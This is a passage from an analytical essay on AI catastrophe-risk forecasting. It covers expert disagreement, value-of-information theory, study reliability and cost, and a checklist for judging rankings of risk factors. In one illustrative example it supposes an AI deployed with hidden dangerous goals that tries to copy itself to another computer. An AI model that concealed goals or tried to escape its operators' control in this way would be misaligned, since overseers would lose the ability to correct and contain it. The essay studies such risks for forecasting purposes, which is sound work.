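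There is better evidence that the groups disagree about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. If the sceptics think the dangerous period is centuries away, they can learn little about it from what happens by 2030.

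Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups nearly agreed about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. This near-agreement is weaker evidence about timing than it appears, because the question changed both the deadline and the severity of the outcome. For the wider set by 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, which are much closer in ratio than the 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The sceptics gave each of three routes to extinction by 2100 a median chance of 0.03% or less, so most of their 7.6% must come from outcomes that people would survive. The two groups could therefore give similar totals while worrying about different outcomes.

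Differences in basic outlook may explain why the same arguments persuaded one group and not the other. The sceptics put more weight on how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Each group's most informative 2030 question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. But readers of the online summary questioned whether the groups differ in their general trust of theoretical arguments. One said the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't support the prediction.

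A project about one topic can't settle this. The 2022 tournament offers a little evidence for a general difference, since experts also gave higher chances of extinction from nuclear weapons and biological risks than superforecasters did. But the gap was much larger for AI, so a general tendency to worry would not explain most of it.

Poorly chosen questions probably account for some of the low scores. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of it scored zero for the median person in each group. One participant thought such a demonstration would be too easy to mean much. The question about METR had a similar weakness, since an AI might have the three abilities "only barely", as one sceptic noted. People who expect dangerous AI may imagine a more alarming "yes" than people who don't, and the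 two groups will then appear to disagree about what the same event would mean.

The organisers also asked for questions that would most change each group's beliefs, which is a search for information rather than convergence. A search for VOD would look for events that the groups consider important for the same reasons but to which they assign different probabilities. People can disagree widely even when the answer to a single question would resolve most of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such a question is unlikely to exist, because people would already disagree less if it did. But in one of their own invented examples, two people put the risk at 1% and 40% because they disagree about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, while agreeing on the risk with and without it. Learning whether it will would remove 99% of their disagreement. There may be no such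 question for the participants, but 250 ideas and 33 quick forecasts aren't enough to rule one out, especially as nobody forecast the combined effect of several events.

All of these results assume that people can predict how they would change their minds, which the participants' answers give reason to doubt. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant thought that two increasingly deadly AI disasters would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. In forecasts that took about an hour, on a version of the same question, the median was 17%. That was below the group's starting estimate, so the disasters would have lowered it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

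Rosenberg and colleagues see another inconsistency in the concerned group, which often expected policy questions to make little difference, even though some of its members lowered their estimates after governments began to respond to AI. One of them went from 60% to 30% within two months. This evidence is less clear, because the group did expect one regulation question to matter substantially, with a median risk of 18% if the answer was "yes" and 28% if it was "no". General public attention is also a different event from a particular law.

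Experience from other fields suggests that people seldom abandon their position in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 completed collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said that both theories had become more precise. These are recollections from people who finished their projects, so they may overstate how well such collaborations usually go. They also don't show whether anyone changed their mind in the way they had predicted.

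A direct test would compare the update each person predicted with the one they actually make. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) proposes that opposing schools of thought make reputational bets on divisive questions, with scorecards that encourage them to honour the results. The METR question would suit such a bet. When Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the sceptics' probabilities for the finding with the concerned group's, the median information it would give the sceptics rose about 120-fold. A sceptic called Kim put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% but promised to raise it to 5% if evaluators reported the three abilities by the end of 2030. If they do and Kim's estimate hardly moves, Kim's conditional forecast was wrong about how Kim would respond to the finding.

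## Deciding whether the top-ranked proposition is worth investigating

The proposition whose answer would remove the most uncertainty about a catastrophe may still be a poor choice for research, because the answer might not change what anyone does or the research might be too unreliable or too expensive. To decide whether to investigate it, a researcher needs the decision value of information, which is the expected gain from making a better choice after learning the answer. This gain is measured in money, lives or some other outcome rather than in bits.

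### Howard's objection

In *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard argued against using Shannon's measure of information for decisions. The measure depends only on probabilities, so losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. According to Howard, most attempts to apply Shannon's theory outside communications had "come to grief", and any theory that ignores consequences was bound to fail as a guide to which uncertainties matter.

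In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. It doesn't know what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost could be anything from zero to one unit of money, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to two units, with all values in each range equally likely. In the table, one unit is $1 million.

| What the company learns first | Best bid | Expected profit | Gain from learning |
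|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.25 million | $281,000 | |
| Its own cost | $1 million plus half the cost | $292,000 | $10,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just below the rival, if the rival bids over $500,000 | $563,000 | $281,000 |
| Both | Just below the rival, if the rival bids more than the cost | $583,000 | $302,000 |

Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as knowing the cost, even though the two have nearly the same entropy (7.6 and 6.6 bits, to the nearest $10,000). The bid is worth more because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract, while knowing the cost only helps it avoid some unprofitable bids.

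Howard used these figures as upper limits. No study of the company's costs can be worth more than the $10,000 gain from knowing them perfectly, so the company shouldn't hire accountants to investigate unless they charge much less than that.

### Evidence from medical decisions

The usual name for this upper limit is the expected value of perfect information. For a proposition c,

decision value of c = expected value of the best choice after learning c − value of the best choice now.

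In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) compared the expected value of perfect information with other measures of sensitivity, including entropy-based ones, on three published medical problems. They argue that the other measures reflect how likely the decision is to change but not how much better the new choice would be. The improvement is often small, so these measures can greatly overstate how much an uncertainty matters. A ranking by mutual information with a catastrophe does not reflect even whether the decision would change.

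A second paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999), tests threshold analysis instead of entropy. Threshold analysis measures how far an input must move before a different option becomes best. The paper reanalysed a 1987 study of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected benefit of 108 weeks of quality-adjusted survival. The original researchers had concluded that this choice was sensitive to five inputs, above all to how much combining the treatments improved disease-free survival.

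Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain inputs probability distributions and simulated the decision. Learning the true values of all of them would add about 6.1 weeks, or 5.6%. Learning any one of the five supposedly sensitive inputs would add less than 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival with radiation alone, which the original study had not listed as sensitive. Felli and Hazen partly guessed the distributions from the ranges in that study, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the case shows that even a method designed around decisions can lead to the wrong inputs if it doesn't account for the size of the benefit.

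### When the more informative proposition is worth nothing

The same thing can happen with a catastrophe. Suppose a policy would certainly prevent the catastrophe and would cost 10% of the loss it prevents. The policy is worth adopting only if the risk is above 10%. The risk is now 5%, so the best choice is to do nothing. The table compares two invented propositions.

| Proposition | Chance it is true | Risk if true | Risk if false | Mutual information | Decision value |
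|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.037 bits | 0 |
| B | 10% | 15% | 3.9% | 0.012 bits | 0.5% of the loss |

Proposition A carries three times as much information as B, but both possible answers leave the risk below 10%, so neither would change the choice. If B is true, the policy saves 15% of the loss and costs 10% of it, a net gain of 5%. B has a one in ten chance of being true, so learning whether it is true is worth 0.5% of the loss, or $5 billion if the loss is $1 trillion.

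*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes a similar problem in choosing between three sites. Some factors strongly affect a probability without changing which site is best, while factors with weaker effects may be more likely to change the best site.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when the target matters for policy, the events that predict it must matter too, in proportion to how strongly they are related to it and how likely they are to happen. Proposition A is a counterexample because it is irrelevant to anyone deciding on this policy, even though it is as likely to be true as false and has a large effect on the estimated risk.

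### The case for using bits anyway

Howard's objection is decisive when there is one decision-maker with a known set of choices. A published AI risk model usually has many readers, and some of them will face choices that nobody has thought of yet. Readers may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. An information score can be calculated without identifying those choices or resolving that disagreement.

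Changing the cost of the policy shows why it helps to know so little about the choice.

| Cost of the policy, as a share of the loss | Value of learning A | Value of learning B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.75% | 0 |
| 5% | 2.25% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 0.75% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 14% | 0 | 0.1% |

If the policy costs less than 5% of the loss, the best choice now is to adopt it, and learning A is valuable because it might save that cost. Learning A is worth more than learning B for policies that cost between 0.5% and 8.1% of the loss, and learning B is worth more for those that cost between 8.1% and 15%. An analyst who doesn't know which policies readers will consider could reasonably rank A first.

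Mutual information adds up the decision values for all possible costs. If V(t) is the value of learning c when the policy costs a fraction t of the loss, then

I(U; c) = (1 / ln 2) × ∫₀¹ V(t) / [t (1 − t)] dt.

For A this gives 0.037 bits again. Dividing by t(1 − t) gives cheap policies more weight, so policies costing 0.1% to 1% of the loss count about as much in total as those costing 1% to 10%. Without that division, the integral would be half the variance reduction. Choosing between entropy and variance therefore partly means deciding which policies matter most.

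The information score equals the decision value exactly when the decision-maker's reward is the log score of their forecast. If a forecaster earns $1 million for each bit of this score, learning A is worth $37,000 on average and learning B $12,000. The information score suits a forecasting team better than a government, whose losses depend on what happens and how it responds.

Decision values can also be hard to compare across decisions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures of the value of information, the increase in expected utility and the highest price the decision-maker would pay for it. In its examples, the two measures give the same ranking within one decision but can give different rankings across several.

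The objection doesn't change which root comes first in Pilditch's network. New calculations from the published inputs show that learning about susceptibility is worth at least as much as learning about any other root, whatever a policy of this kind costs. If the policy costs 1% of the loss, learning about susceptibility is worth 0.80% of the loss, compared with 0.38% for opacity and 0.35% for viable design. If it costs 5%, learning about susceptibility is worth 0.58%, and learning about any one of the other four roots is worth nothing. Above 7.9%, learning about any single root is worth nothing, because no answer could raise the risk enough to justify the policy.

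### Imperfect evidence

These figures assume that research will determine for certain whether the system is susceptible. A real study may wrongly indicate that it is, or miss a susceptibility that exists. Howard noted that the same method can account for a source's errors, whether they come from chance, incompetence or dishonesty.

Suppose a study of susceptibility is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Susceptibility has a 20% chance of being true, so the chance of a positive result is

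0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Half of these positive results are false alarms, so a positive result raises the chance of susceptibility only to 50% and the risk of catastrophe to 3.9%. A negative result lowers the risk to 0.46%. The expected information is then

0.1169 − (0.32 × 0.2396 + 0.68 × 0.0426) = 0.0113 bits.

This is 30% of the 0.0373 bits from a fully reliable answer, and only slightly more than the 0.0099 bits from a fully reliable answer about viable design. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability and adds the decision value for two policies.

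| How often the study is right | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result | Mutual information | Value if the policy costs 1% of the loss | Value if the policy costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.9% | 0.76% | 0.0049 bits | 0.15% | 0 |
| 80% | 3.9% | 0.46% | 0.0113 bits | 0.36% | 0 |
| 90% | 5.5% | 0.21% | 0.0213 bits | 0.58% | 0.12% |
| 100% | 7.9% | 0% | 0.0373 bits | 0.80% | 0.58% |

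The information a study provides falls quickly as its reliability drops, and its decision value can disappear. For the policy that costs 5%, the study is worthless unless it is right more than about 87% of the time, because a positive result from a less reliable study leaves the risk below 5%. Several weak studies could still be valuable together if their errors are independent. Two positive results from such studies, each right 80% of the time, would raise the chance of susceptibility to 80% and the risk to 6.3%, enough to justify the policy.

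Researchers should score the study they could carry out, because available methods may not test a high-ranked proposition well, while a lower-ranked one may have a clear test.

### Cost and timing

When studies have different costs, a simple approach is to rank them by information per dollar. Suppose the 80% reliable study of susceptibility costs $3 million and a conclusive study of viable design costs $1 million. The first provides 0.0038 bits per million dollars and the second 0.0099, so viable design moves ahead of susceptibility.

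This works best when a budget can pay for many small studies. With $3 million and only these two options, the cheaper study leaves $2 million unspent and provides less total information than the expensive one. A funder with few options should compare whole sets of studies that fit the budget, accounting for any overlap between their answers.

Decision value can also show whether any study is worth its cost, but information per dollar can't, because bits and dollars are different units. *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information* explains that in health care, a decision should rest on current evidence if the expected value of further research is no greater than its cost.

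Producing the ranking also takes a lot of labour, which McCaslin and colleagues consider a main limitation of their method. They recommend the full process only for especially valuable topics with large research budgets. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less keen to rate the resulting questions. If a funder can afford only one or two studies and already knows which choice they would inform, calculating the decision value directly may take less work than building and scoring a network.

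An answer must also arrive before the decision it would inform. The four questions that the concerned experts in that study found most informative all had deadlines of 2040 or later. A government choosing a policy in 2028 can't use an answer from 2070, so a less informative question that resolves in 2027 would be more useful. If the government can wait, it should weigh the risk it runs in the meantime against the value of the answer.

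### Warning signs and causes

A high score can also mislead someone looking for a way to reduce the risk, because mutual information is symmetric and doesn't distinguish a cause from a warning sign.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers deploy an AI with hidden dangerous goals. Such an AI has an 80% chance of causing a visible incident, such as an attempt to copy itself to another computer, and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. For an AI without such goals, the chances are 5% and 1%. The incident is harmless and does not affect whether a catastrophe occurs. The overall risk of catastrophe is 4.9%, which rises to 26% if we learn that an incident has happened and falls to 1.9% if we learn that none has. Learning whether an incident has happened reduces the entropy of the catastrophe by an expected 0.060 bits, or 21% of the maximum, so the incident is a good warning sign.

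If developers blocked every attempt at copying but left the AI's goals unchanged, the risk would still be 4.9%, and they would lose the warning that an attempt provides. Preventing the hidden goals would cut the risk to 1%.

A proposition can also score low even though it concerns something important. Suppose a safeguard is 99.9% certain to be in place, and the risk is 1% with it and 30% without it. Learning whether it is in place provides only 0.0011 bits of information on average, because the answer is almost certainly yes, but keeping it in place is still very important.

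Information scores can mislead about interventions even in a network that represents causes. In Pilditch's network, halving the probability of susceptibility, of a viable design, or of a feasible build would each halve the risk of catastrophe, yet susceptibility has nearly four times the information score of either of the others. The best target for intervention depends on which probability people can reduce most easily, and the network doesn't include that information.

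McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. This is reasonable for finding warning signs. The researchers suggest, for example, that governments may be paying too much attention to AI capabilities and investment compared with direct signs of misalignment or harm. But their scores don't show which events a government should try to prevent. They leave that question to a later stage, in which forecasters estimate how much each policy would reduce the risk and what it would cost.

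*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly recommends different models for different questions. A model used to decide whether a risk has crossed a limit must be clear about the limit, while a model used to choose between safety measures must accurately describe how each would reduce the risk. A rough estimate that gets the direction right may be enough to choose between safety measures, but enforcing a limit may require a cautious upper estimate.

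### A checklist for someone else's ranking

1. **The target.** Find the exact outcome and deadline, and set aside any proposition that repeats part of the target's definition.
2. **The wording.** Find out whether each proposition stands alone or assumes that earlier ones are true, and whether splitting or merging any of them would change the order.
3. **The source of the numbers.** Check that the probabilities are consistent, and recalculate the ranking without each forecaster in turn.
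4. **Stability.** Vary the inputs within plausible ranges and treat propositions that often swap places as tied.
5. **Combinations.** Look for scores of pairs or groups as well as single propositions.
6. **The available evidence.** Replace the value of a perfect answer with the value of a feasible study, allowing for its errors, cost and completion date.
7. **The decision.** Name a choice that the answer could change and estimate the gain. If there are too many possible choices to list, test a few policies with different costs.
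8. **The intended use.** For monitoring, an association is enough. For prevention, ask for evidence that changing the proposition would change the risk.
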